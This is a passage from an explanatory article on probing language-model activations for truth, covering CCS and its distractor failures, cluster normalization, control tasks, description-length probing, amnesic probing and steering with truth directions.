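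Farquhar and colleagues write that logistic regression worked well in all their experiments, but they report only its training accuracy. Their clearest case of a missed answer is T5-11B on DBpedia, where the task is to pick a short text's topic from two options. Every unsupervised method performed at about chance, while logistic regression solved the task. They conclude that the activations encode the answer linearly, though perhaps not saliently enough for unsupervised methods to find. That may well be right, but training accuracy alone can't establish it. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) repeated several of the experiments on smaller models and tested on a held-out 30% of the data, so its supervised scores are a better reference.

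Even a good score on new questions doesn't show that the probe reads the model's latent belief.

### Any yes-or-no property satisfies the loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the CCS loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies it perfectly. Let h be a function that gives each question q the value 0 or 1. It could stand for whether a film review is favourable, or equally for whether the review has an even number of letters. Their first theorem concerns the probe with

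p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

This probe has a CCS loss of zero, and its answers are exactly h(q). The proof puts these values into the two losses and into the average that CCS uses to answer:

Consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

Confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, since either h or 1 − h is 0

Average: ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, but it can come as close as we like.

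The second theorem starts from an arbitrary probe p, good or bad. Let f(q) be its answer to each question, and let g(q) be any other set of answers. Wherever f and g agree, we keep the probe's two probabilities. Wherever they differ, we replace each probability by one minus itself. In symbols, with x standing for either text of the pair,

p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)], where a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

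The sign ⊕ extends "exclusive or" (XOR) to probabilities. When both inputs are 0 or 1, it gives 1 if exactly one input is 1. The new probe p′ answers g(q) and has the same loss as p.

For example, the pair 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss is the same for both pairs, but the original confidence loss is lower for the second, whose probabilities are lower. The theorem therefore requires Farquhar and colleagues' symmetrical version, which squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. That smallest value is 0.1 for both pairs.

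The theorems treat a probe as any function from texts to probabilities. A real CCS probe has to compute each probability from a single weighted sum of an activation's entries, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a probe may be unable to express an arbitrary property. This restriction rules out few splits when an activation has more entries than there are training texts, since some linear probe can then usually split the training questions in almost any way with a loss close to zero. Most of these splits would be meaningless on new questions, but their training loss is about as low as that of the meaningful ones.

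Which probe we get then depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Schouten and Bloem found that CCS is biased towards directions of high variance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the favoured direction is not guaranteed to be the truth. That direction may depend on the prompt, the model or the optimiser.

### Banana and Shed

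Farquhar and colleagues examined what training finds in practice on three models: Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that processes text from left to right; T5-11B, which the original CCS paper also used; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. In each experiment, they compared an ordinary prompt with a modified one. They tested CCS, the top principal component, k-means (which sorts the pair differences into two clusters), logistic regression and an untrained random probe, each with 50 random seeds. They report all 50 CCS runs, not only the one with the lowest loss.

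In the first experiment, the task was to tell whether a film review from the IMDb dataset was positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" in the other half. All the unsupervised methods did well on Chinchilla with the ordinary prompt, but their accuracy dropped to 50% with the added words. The top principal component and k-means predicted the random word with high accuracy instead. The CCS runs differed only in their starting weights, but they fell into two groups, and a substantial number predicted the random word with 100% accuracy.

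The activations still contained the sentiment of the reviews. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations along their first three principal components, the points fell into two main groups according to the random word and separated less clearly by sentiment. This evidence doesn't depend on logistic regression or its training accuracy.

On DBpedia, by contrast, the correct answer varied most and the random word came second, so the top principal component and k-means mostly found the correct answer. CCS sometimes found the correct answer and sometimes the random word. The random words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models, but some of its CCS probes still learned them. So unsupervised methods miss the correct answer when the added words cause more variation than it does.

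### How a word in both texts can matter

Both texts of a pair end in the same random word, so one would expect the word to cancel when the probe compares them. It doesn't cancel if the model also represents the combination of the random word with the word before it. Suppose some entry of the activation has these values:

| End of the text | Entry |
|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 |
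| positive. Shed | −1 |
| negative. Shed | 1 |

The mean of this entry is 0 for both the "positive" texts and the "negative" texts, so subtracting the means changes nothing. The difference between the two texts of a pair is 2 for every Banana review and −2 for every Shed review. A CCS probe along this entry is consistent and confident. It is the probe from the first theorem, with h = 1 for reviews that end in "Banana".

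The entry is an XOR of two features, which a weighted sum of the separate features can't produce, as the square of film reviews showed. A model would have to compute it, for no obvious reason. Marks (2024) thought it implausible that models do this and set out to refute it in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. Marks used statements about the locations of cities, half with "Alice:" in front and half with "Bob:", together with their negations. Supervised probes trained on activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B could classify, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared in the text. This still worked after Marks subtracted the means of the negated and unnegated statements separately, which makes "not" itself unreadable.

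The finding may not hold for every model. In the discussion below Marks's post, another researcher reports a similar test on a different model, with accuracies above 90% for the two separate features but at most 75% for their XOR. A linear probe could reach 75% on the XOR using only the two separate features.

We can't fix CCS by removing all such combinations, because truth is one of them. In the film example, a text is true when the review and the final word match. Marks's result also makes a high supervised score harder to interpret, since the probes read a property that the model had no apparent use for.

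### Alice's opinions

In their second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced "Banana" with an opinion, which is more likely to appear in real text. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. They followed each review with either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and then the usual pair of answers. On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment. The CCS runs no longer fell into two groups. The same problem appeared at all the Chinchilla layers they tested. A single mention of Alice's view was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL showed a similarly clear effect only when they repeated it several times.

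The probe may have found a representation of what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues note that it may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text, which is again an XOR. The probe misses the sentiment in both cases, but if it only detects matching words, the experiment is weaker evidence that models store the beliefs of simulated characters in a truth-like form.

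In the third experiment, Farquhar and colleagues never state Alice's opinion on the text in question. The prompt contains worked examples from DBpedia in which Alice names the right topic, except that she refuses to answer "company" because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts are about companies. They set each probe's sign using the other half, so a probe that matches Alice's answers scores below 50% on companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers on companies while performing well on other topics. The top principal component and k-means mostly matched the correct topic. Which answer is true is debatable, because the texts end with what "Alice says", and she would give a wrong answer about a company.

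The effect seems to depend on the model. With T5-11B, the CCS probes scored about 60% on other topics and much better on companies under both prompts, as if they had mostly learned to recognise companies. With T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy was high throughout. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the Chinchilla result in Mistral-7B. No CCS probe followed Alice's opinion, and the top principal component was right on every text about a company. Yet Alice's opinion reduced the accuracy of the model's own zero-shot answers on companies from 96% to 39%. So here the unsupervised probe recovered the correct answer when the model's output did not, which is what its designers had hoped for. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Mistral-7B is too small to represent Alice's implied opinion as clearly as Chinchilla does.

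### One question in three prompts

The last change to the prompt added no competing opinion. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla questions from TruthfulQA, each with a proposed answer to judge as true or false. One version contained only the question and answer. A second added instructions to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths, and a third addressed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. Accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with the other two, especially for the top principal component and k-means. For the T5 models, the differences were less systematic, and T5-11B mostly stayed at chance.

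Laurito and colleagues considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, and on that dataset their own results varied too much for a conclusion. They therefore used CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements, many of them designed to trick a model. These are the average accuracies for Mistral-7B in percent:

| Probe | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
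| Top principal component | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Logistic regression | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The supervised probe scores 81% with all three prompts, while the top principal component scores 13 points higher with the instructions. Without the supervised result, we might conclude that the instructions made the model better at judging the statements. The supervised result suggests instead that the answers were just as readable under the plain prompt, and that the instructions made them more salient. The comparison isn't conclusive, because some of the information the supervised probe uses may cancel in the pair differences. But it does show how much an unsupervised score can depend on wording that shouldn't affect what the model knows.

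Farquhar and colleagues see no principled way to choose among the prompts. Picking the most accurate one would require labels.

### Could we list the candidates?

One reply to these experiments, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that CCS can find other truth-like features, but if there are only a few, we could list them all and identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge. For example, a feature that tracks human opinion should not favor either answer to a question that no human can answer, while a feature that represents a more capable model's own belief might favor one.

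Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Adding more rules of logic to the loss might exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but not a consistent set of false beliefs. This is an argument about what models probably represent, and the experiments can't settle how long the list is because in the clearest cases the experimenters added the competing feature.

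They expect similar trouble for methods that don't use the CCS loss, partly because CCS and PCA give similar answers despite their different designs. Two methods that are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors would agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In all their comparisons, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this calculation predicts, though some of that agreement may come from questions that are easy or hard for any probe. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe internal coherence maximization as competitive with training on human labels on the three benchmarks where it beat CCS. Canavan and colleagues have since tested such methods on data in which sycophancy or political leaning competes with the truth.

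### Removing the distraction before training

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called cluster normalization. It averages the two activations of each pair and runs a clustering algorithm on the averages to sort the pairs into groups. It then subtracts the "positive" and "negative" means within each group instead of across the whole dataset, and rescales the activations within each group. Training proceeds as before, with CCS or PCA.

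With the random words, the averages fall into a Banana cluster and a Shed cluster. Within the Banana cluster, the combination entry from the table above is 1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" text. Subtracting the means turns all of these into 0, and the same happens in the Shed cluster, which removes the distraction. The truth signal should remain because each pair contains one true and one false text, so an entry that is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones averages to 0 in every pair and can't influence the clustering.

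This requires that the average of a pair contains no information about the answer, which Laurito and colleagues name as a possible limitation. The requirement could fail for film reviews, because both texts in a pair contain the same review, so information about whether it is favourable remains in the average. If that information were salient enough to determine the clusters, one cluster would contain only favourable reviews, and subtracting that cluster's means would remove truth along with the final word.

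Laurito and colleagues trained 50 probes per setting on activations from layer 24 of Mistral-7B. The table gives average accuracies on IMDb reviews in percent, and its first row uses the researchers' own random words.

| Distraction | CCS | CCS, cluster-normalized | Top component | Top component, cluster-normalized | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
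| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

On the random words, cluster normalization raises CCS from 7% to 61% of the distance between guessing and the supervised probe, and the top component from 2% to 70%. With normalization, the two methods reach 77% and 81% accuracy using only the pair differences and no training labels. The differences must therefore have contained much of the answer, so missing information did not cause the 53% accuracy without normalization.

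With random words in the prompt, the repaired probes still trail the supervised probe by 13 to 17 points. They also do worse than Mistral-7B's zero-shot answers without the random words, which are right 86% of the time. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, the model's zero-shot accuracy is only 59%, and repaired CCS beats it by 18 points. The repair hardly improves the top component there. Across the six models that Laurito and colleagues tested, the repair usually helped, though less against Alice's opinion than against random words, and in Phi-2 it made the probes worse at handling her opinion.

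On CommonClaim, cluster normalization changed each average by at most one point. The prompt's wording is the same for every pair in a run, so it doesn't create clusters that the method could separate. Laurito and colleagues describe the remaining problem as distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a simulated speaker, such as Professor Smith, and do not claim to solve it.

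## What near-perfect supervised accuracy shows

Supervised truth probes often come close to 100%. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, report over 95% in all the middle and late layers of Llama-3-8B, for sentences about which languages people speak. A figure like this can seem to support four claims:

- The truth of the statements is decodable from the activations.
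- The model computed it, so neither the probe's own learning nor the wording of the statements explains the score.
- The model uses it to produce its output.
- The model believes it.

Accuracy on held-out statements directly supports only the claim that truth can be decoded from the model's activations. The claims about computation and use need further experiments, and the claim about belief also depends on what counts as a belief. The same problem arises for information other than truth. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge care about what to infer from the presence of information in a network.

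### Fitting labels and predicting them

A linear probe can fit almost any training labels when it has more parameters than training examples. Burns and colleagues use 600 training questions, and GPT-J's activations have 4,096 entries, so a probe on them has 4,096 weights and a bias. If each question supplies one activation, requiring a score of exactly 1 on every true example and −1 on every false one gives 600 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. These equations have a solution whatever the labels are, unless the activations happen to depend on one another in a special way.

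The same thing happens on paper with three points that don't lie on one line. There are eight ways to label them true or false, and a straight line can separate the true from the false in all eight. With four points, a line can do this for at most 14 of the 16 labellings. The film reviews at the corners of a square had one of the labellings that no line can separate. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can likewise fit every labelling of up to 4,097 examples, and it can still fit half of all labellings of 8,194. Perfect accuracy on a training set of this size therefore shows nothing about the model.

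Luck cannot explain 95% accuracy on held-out questions. With coin-toss labels, the probe would get about 200 of 400 new questions right, give or take 10, while 95% accuracy means 380 right. But the test questions have to be new. If an experimenter writes each question in nine wordings and splits those wordings between the training and test sets, the probe may only be recognising questions whose answers were in its training data.

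### What a probe can memorise

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained a probe on the representations of ELMo, an early recurrent language model, to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in a sentence. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed. If "dog" was assigned the preposition tag, every "dog" in the training and test sentences counted as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

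Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results in percent. The control accuracies in the last two rows follow from the other two columns.

| Probe and activations | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo's first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
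| Linear, ELMo's second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained recurrent layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the probe with a hidden layer are almost equally accurate on the real task. On random tags, the hidden layer raises accuracy by more than 20 points, so that probe's 97.3% on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Even the linear probe memorised far more than one might expect from a simple classifier. It was trained on nearly 40,000 sentences, and Hewitt and Liang found that part-of-speech probes were more selective when trained on fewer. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, didn't reliably make probes more selective.

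Selectivity also complicates the choice of a layer. Probes on ELMo's first layer are slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but those on the second are more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise from the first layer, so the probe may tag them partly by recognising them. A half-point lead in accuracy is poor evidence that the property is encoded in one layer rather than the other, and the same caution applies when looking for the best layer for a truth probe.

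Control accuracy depends not only on the probe's capacity to memorise but also on how easily the probe can use the activations to tell words apart. When Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, replaced GPT-2's trained weights with random ones, the control accuracy of logistic regression fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, although the probe's capacity was unchanged. Selectivity is therefore a fair way to compare probes on the same activations, but a doubtful way to compare models.

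### Random labels for statements

Control tasks need some adapting for truth probes because statements, unlike words, usually occur only once in a dataset. If every statement got its own random label, the test labels would be unrelated to the training set. Any probe would then score about 50% on the control task, however good it was at memorising, so every truth probe would look perfectly selective.

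The random labels have to attach to something that recurs, such as the city in "The city of Paris is in France". We toss a coin once for each city and, if Paris comes up heads, label every statement about Paris "true", whichever country it names. The test set contains other statements about the same cities. High accuracy would show that the probe can recognise a city and recall its label.

How much this matters for the real truth labels depends on the dataset. If three of the four statements about Paris are false, a probe can get 75% of them right by learning that statements about Paris are usually false, without using the country. Making each city and each country appear equally often in true and false statements removes this advantage. Another precaution is to put all the statements about a city on the same side of the train-test split. Accuracy on the control task then has to drop to 50%,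 because the probe has never seen the coin toss for a new city. If accuracy on the truth labels stays high under the same split, remembered cities can't explain it.

### What the wording gives away

The wording of the statements may also reveal their labels. False statements may, for example, contain "never" more often or use stranger words. A classifier trained only on the text, such as logistic regression on word counts, shows how accurately these cues predict the labels. If it reaches 80%, the cues could account for all but 15 points of a truth probe's 95% accuracy.

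The text-only classifier must contain no factual knowledge, though, because a classifier with the relevant facts can label a statement correctly from its text alone. Another large language model would score close to 100% on city statements by using the geography it learned in training, and we would learn nothing about flaws in the dataset.

Plausibility is a subtler cue, since language models represent how probable a text is and true sentences are often more probable. For simple statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the statement. With "not" inserted, the correlation is −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". They built a control dataset from non-factual text that ends in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely token,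 and trained probes to tell the two endings apart. These plausibility probes did well on Spanish-English translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95. They did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated. The truth probes did better on average across the test sets, so they must have picked up more than plausibility.

Another control is to train the same probe on an untrained network. (The random probe used as a floor for CCS was the reverse, an untrained probe on a trained network.) In the last row of the table above, a linear probe tags 96.3% of words correctly even though the recurrent layers have random weights, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's trained first layer. However, these random layers received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, and a word's part of speech can usually be predicted from the word alone. When Li and colleagues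 randomised all of GPT-2, logistic regression fell from 89.6% to 38.8%.

For truth, the control should give a clearer result if the experimenter also randomises the word vectors. A network with random weights contains no information about where any city is. A probe on such a network should score about 50% on a balanced dataset with new cities in the test set. A score well above that would point to a leak in the dataset.

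### How quickly the probe learns

Accuracy doesn't measure how much effort it takes to extract the labels from the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, she needs one bit for each true/false label. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, she needs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits at p = 0.9 and 3.3 bits at p = 0.1.

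At the start, Bob has no trained probe. Alice therefore sends a first batch of labels at one bit each, and both of them train the same probe on it. She uses this probe to encode the next batch, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The sooner the probe learns, the shorter the message. An invented example with 600 labels compares an easy regularity with a hard one:

| Labels | Easy, bits per label | Easy, bits | Hard, bits per label | Hard, bits |
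|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 1.0 | 40 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 41–80 | 0.4 | 16 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 81–160 | 0.2 | 16 | 0.9 | 72 |
| 161–320 | 0.1 | 16 | 0.6 | 96 |
| 321–600 | 0.1 | 28 | 0.2 | 56 |
| Total | | 116 | | 304 |

After training on all 600 labels, both probes might reach the same accuracy on new examples, but the second message is more than twice as long.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for parts of speech and 91.9% for random tags, but the messages took 96 and 515 kilobits, respectively. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but their message was still longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Across ten versions of the probe on these vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags eight times, but their message was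 never shorter.

The advantage is less clear for untrained networks. In one part-of-speech comparison, accuracy was 97.8% with trained layers and 95.7% with random ones, and the message was about 50% longer for the random layers. But the error rate was also nearly twice as high, at 4.3% compared with 2.2%, so accuracy already showed the difference.

The method takes little compute for truth probes because it only requires training the same probe on growing shares of the labels. A short message shows that the activations contain a strong regularity, but not that the regularity is truth. The message would also be very short if some word appeared in every true statement and no false ones.

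### What a weighted sum can't work out

There is also a good reason to take a linear probe's high accuracy seriously. If the activation represented only the city and the country separately, with no information about whether they belong together, the probe's output would be one number for the city plus another for the country. As with the film reviews and their final words, the probe could then classify at most three of the four pairings of Paris and Rome with France and Italy correctly.

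A linear probe that is nearly perfect on a balanced set of statements placing cities in countries must be using something the network computed that depends on whether the city and country match. Even an untrained network may have activation entries that happen to respond to particular pairs, and with enough labels a probe could use them to classify pairs like those it has seen. But neither the probe's weights nor its labels contain the location of a city missing from the probe's training set, so if the probe still classifies statements about that city correctly, the knowledge comes from the model. Linear probes are preferable here because more powerful probes could do the matching themselves.

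The argument fails when a weighted sum of other features is enough to separate true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark also use statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". If one entry of the activation grows with the first number and another grows equally with the second, the first entry minus the second is positive exactly when the statement is true. A linear probe can then be perfect even if the model never compared the numbers. Mixing in statements of the form "x is smaller than y", as Marks and Tegmark do for some of their probes, prevents this, because the same difference gives the wrong answer for half of the data.

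Even where the argument works, it doesn't show what the model computed. An entry that responds to Paris together with France might represent truth, or it might represent only what Marks and Tegmark call "close association", in which case the probe would misclassify statements containing "not". The argument also doesn't show that the model uses the result, as Marks's probes for XORs illustrate.

### Erasing what the probe reads

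One can test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and seeing whether the model does worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier for a grammatical property, removed the directions it relied on from every activation, and repeated both steps on what was left until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. For comparison, they removed an equal number of random directions.

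BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any removal. The table shows what became of it, in percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
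| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe can identify where phrases begin and end far more accurately than the 59% from guessing the most common label, but BERT predicts words just as well without this information. Removing part of speech lowers word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, and removing random directions instead causes less than half that drop. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing them meant removing 738 directions from activations with only 768 entries, and removing almost any 738 would ruin the activations. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction, though they compared only six properties.

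BERT may still use information about phrases. In this experiment, it could see the word it had to predict, and Elazar and colleagues erased the information at the end of the network, where earlier layers might already have used it. When they hid the word, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. The method may also remove too much, because it erases anything correlated with the property, or too little, because it leaves information that isn't linearly decodable.

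The corresponding experiment for truth would be to erase the truth direction and then ask the model factual questions. The 2023 replication of CCS erased the direction but measured the effect only on other probes.

### Steering with a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark instead pushed activations along a truth direction to see whether the model's answers would change. To find which activations affect the answer, they first used a prompt ending with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", which the model was meant to continue with "TRUE" or "FALSE". They ran the model on the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and copied activations from this run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time. Copying had a strong effect at the statement's last word and full stop, among other places, and they probed and intervened at that word and full stop.

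They then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements, and subtracted it for true ones. The length of the step was such that, measured by the probe, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. Let D be the average difference between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". The effect of the intervention on false statements is

(D after the intervention − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

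If D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the intervention raises the −0.6 to 0.45, the effect is 1.05/1.4 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model treats false statements just like true ones. The table shows effects on Spanish-English translations in two sizes of LLaMA-2.

| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
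|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference-in-means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Plausible and implausible text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
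| Plausible and implausible text | Difference-in-means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The truth probes classify these translations about equally well, but their directions differ greatly in how much they change the 13-billion-parameter model's output. When the probes are trained only on cities, the difference-in-means direction has about five times the effect of the logistic regression direction. This difference mostly disappears in the larger model.

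The two-entry example from the beginning suggests why a direction can classify statements accurately but have little influence on a model's output. There, truth moved the first entry by 2, and logistic regression used the direction (1, −1) to cancel an unrelated property. Moving the false statement at (1, 2) along this direction until its score matches a true statement's takes it to (2, 1). This makes only half of the required change in the first entry and adds an unwanted change in the second. Difference-in-means moves the statement to (3, 2), where a true statement with the same unrelated property lies. So if a logistic regression direction has little effect on a model's output, the model may still use truth, along a somewhat different direction.

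A large effect isn't conclusive either. The difference-in-means direction from the plausibility dataset has an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the smaller model, more than any logistic regression truth probe there, although it classifies truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because truth and probability nearly coincide for the translations, but they list it among the questions they couldn't answer. Part of the truth directions' effect might also come from plausibility, which can't be ruled out until someone repeats the intervention on statements where truth and probability diverge. The prompt also contained an explicit question about whether each statement was true, and a model might compute truth to answer it without relying on truth in ordinary writing.

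In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) describe a property that a linear probe can decode but whose average direction does not improve accuracy. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems step by step, copied activations from this reasoning into runs where the model had to answer at once, and labelled each activation by whether the model then answered correctly. A linear probe predicts this label with an average AUROC of 0.84 over 25 tasks, and probes trained on one task usually perform above chance on others. But when they turned the activation before the answer towards the average direction for the task, accuracy stayed at 46%. Using a separate direction for each question raised it to 85%, though building these directions requires activations already known to produce the right answer to that question.

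### Why training might produce a truth direction

Ravfogel and colleagues propose that a model trained to predict text learns to separate true statements from false ones because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to go on to write that the earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

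They looked for this pattern in news articles whose events carry factuality labels. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false events were spread at random. This is only indirect support, because the labels record whether an event happened according to the article. If an article reports that a merger did not take place, the merger counts as a false event, even though the report may well be true.

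Their main evidence is a small transformer trained on sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in France, Paris, Italy, Rome. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are very many attributes, knowing which case applies saves the network

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the last token. That is one bit at ρ = 0.5 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

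The network distinguishes true statements from false ones by comparing the attribute in the text with the one it has memorised. In simplified form, "France" adds the memorised answer, Paris, to a running vector, and the attribute in the text is subtracted. If the text has Paris, the two cancel. If it has Rome, a +1 for Paris and a −1 for Rome are left over. True statements therefore gather around one point with false ones on all sides, and no linear probe can separate them. The network then rescales every vector to length 1. Suppose some other entry is 1 in both cases. After rescaling, it is still 1 for a true statement but shrinks to 1/√3, or about 0.58, for a false one, because the leftovers take up part of the length. A threshold of 0.8 on this entry now separates true from false. The rescaling also makes the network's prediction of the next attribute more confident after a true statement.

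In a one-layer network with ρ = 0.99, memorisation took fewer than 1,000 training batches. The linear encoding of truth appeared only after about 7,500 batches, around when the network stopped confidently predicting the correct attribute after a false statement. So in this network, the truth encoding became decodable at about the time it became useful. Small transformers trained on English sentences about facts went through the same two phases.

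Llama-3-8B behaves in some ways as the hypothesis predicts. The probability of the correct word in a sentence was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a multiple of the difference-in-means direction at layer 11 tended to raise it again, so a truth direction affected how the model completed ordinary sentences, even though the prompt contained no question about truth. Ravfogel and colleagues don't claim that Llama uses the same mechanism as their small network. They call that mechanism one route to a truth encoding, and probably not the only one. In the small network, the "true" attribute is the one that the training data usually pair with a subject. If the data repeated a misconception often enough, the network would treat it as true and encode the correct statement as false.

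## Whether the probe learns the label or the model's belief

The people who label statements for a probe have misconceptions, which may differ from the model's. Where the labellers are wrong and the model's latent belief is right, training on their labels pulls the probe towards what people think and away from that belief. Even if every label is correct, it may be unclear whether the probe reads what people think or what the model believes.

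### From labels to beliefs

A supervised probe, as Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) write in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, is most directly "learning to predict the label, not the actual truth-value". The argument against reading its output as the model's belief has four premises:

1. A label records somebody's judgement that a statement is true or false.
2. Training gives weight to any feature of the activations that predicts the labels.
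3. Among statements that people can label reliably, the true ones are also the ones that most people would call true, that the model would affirm, and that are likely to occur in text.
4. The model may represent each of these properties.

If all four hold, accuracy on such statements cannot show which property the probe reads.

Classifiers often learn incidental features of their training data. In Levinstein and Herrmann's example, a classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand mistakes a cow on sand for a camel. The remedy is to add photographs of cows on sand. The equivalent for a truth probe would be to add correctly labelled statements that people misjudge, but people who could label these statements correctly would no longer misjudge them.

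The need for reliable labels also narrows the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann would leave out "France is hexagonal" and any claim about what a $15 minimum wage does to unemployment, because people would dispute the labels. Many properties coincide with truth among the statements that remain, such as being "true and easily verified online". A probe that detected this property would be perfectly accurate on every usable dataset, but it would reject every true statement that nobody can check, which are the statements researchers want a probe for.

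The table shows two typical training statements on which four properties agree, then statements on which they differ. The entries are simplified for illustration.

| Statement | True? | Would most people call it true? | Would the model affirm it? | Likely text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | no | no | no | no |
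| The city of Paris is not in France. | no | no | no | yes |
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice. | no | yes | no | yes |
| The luminiferous aether transmits light waves. (The model is playing Darwin.) | no | no | yes | yes |
| This program is correct. (It has a bug that no reviewer can find.) | no | yes | yes | yes |

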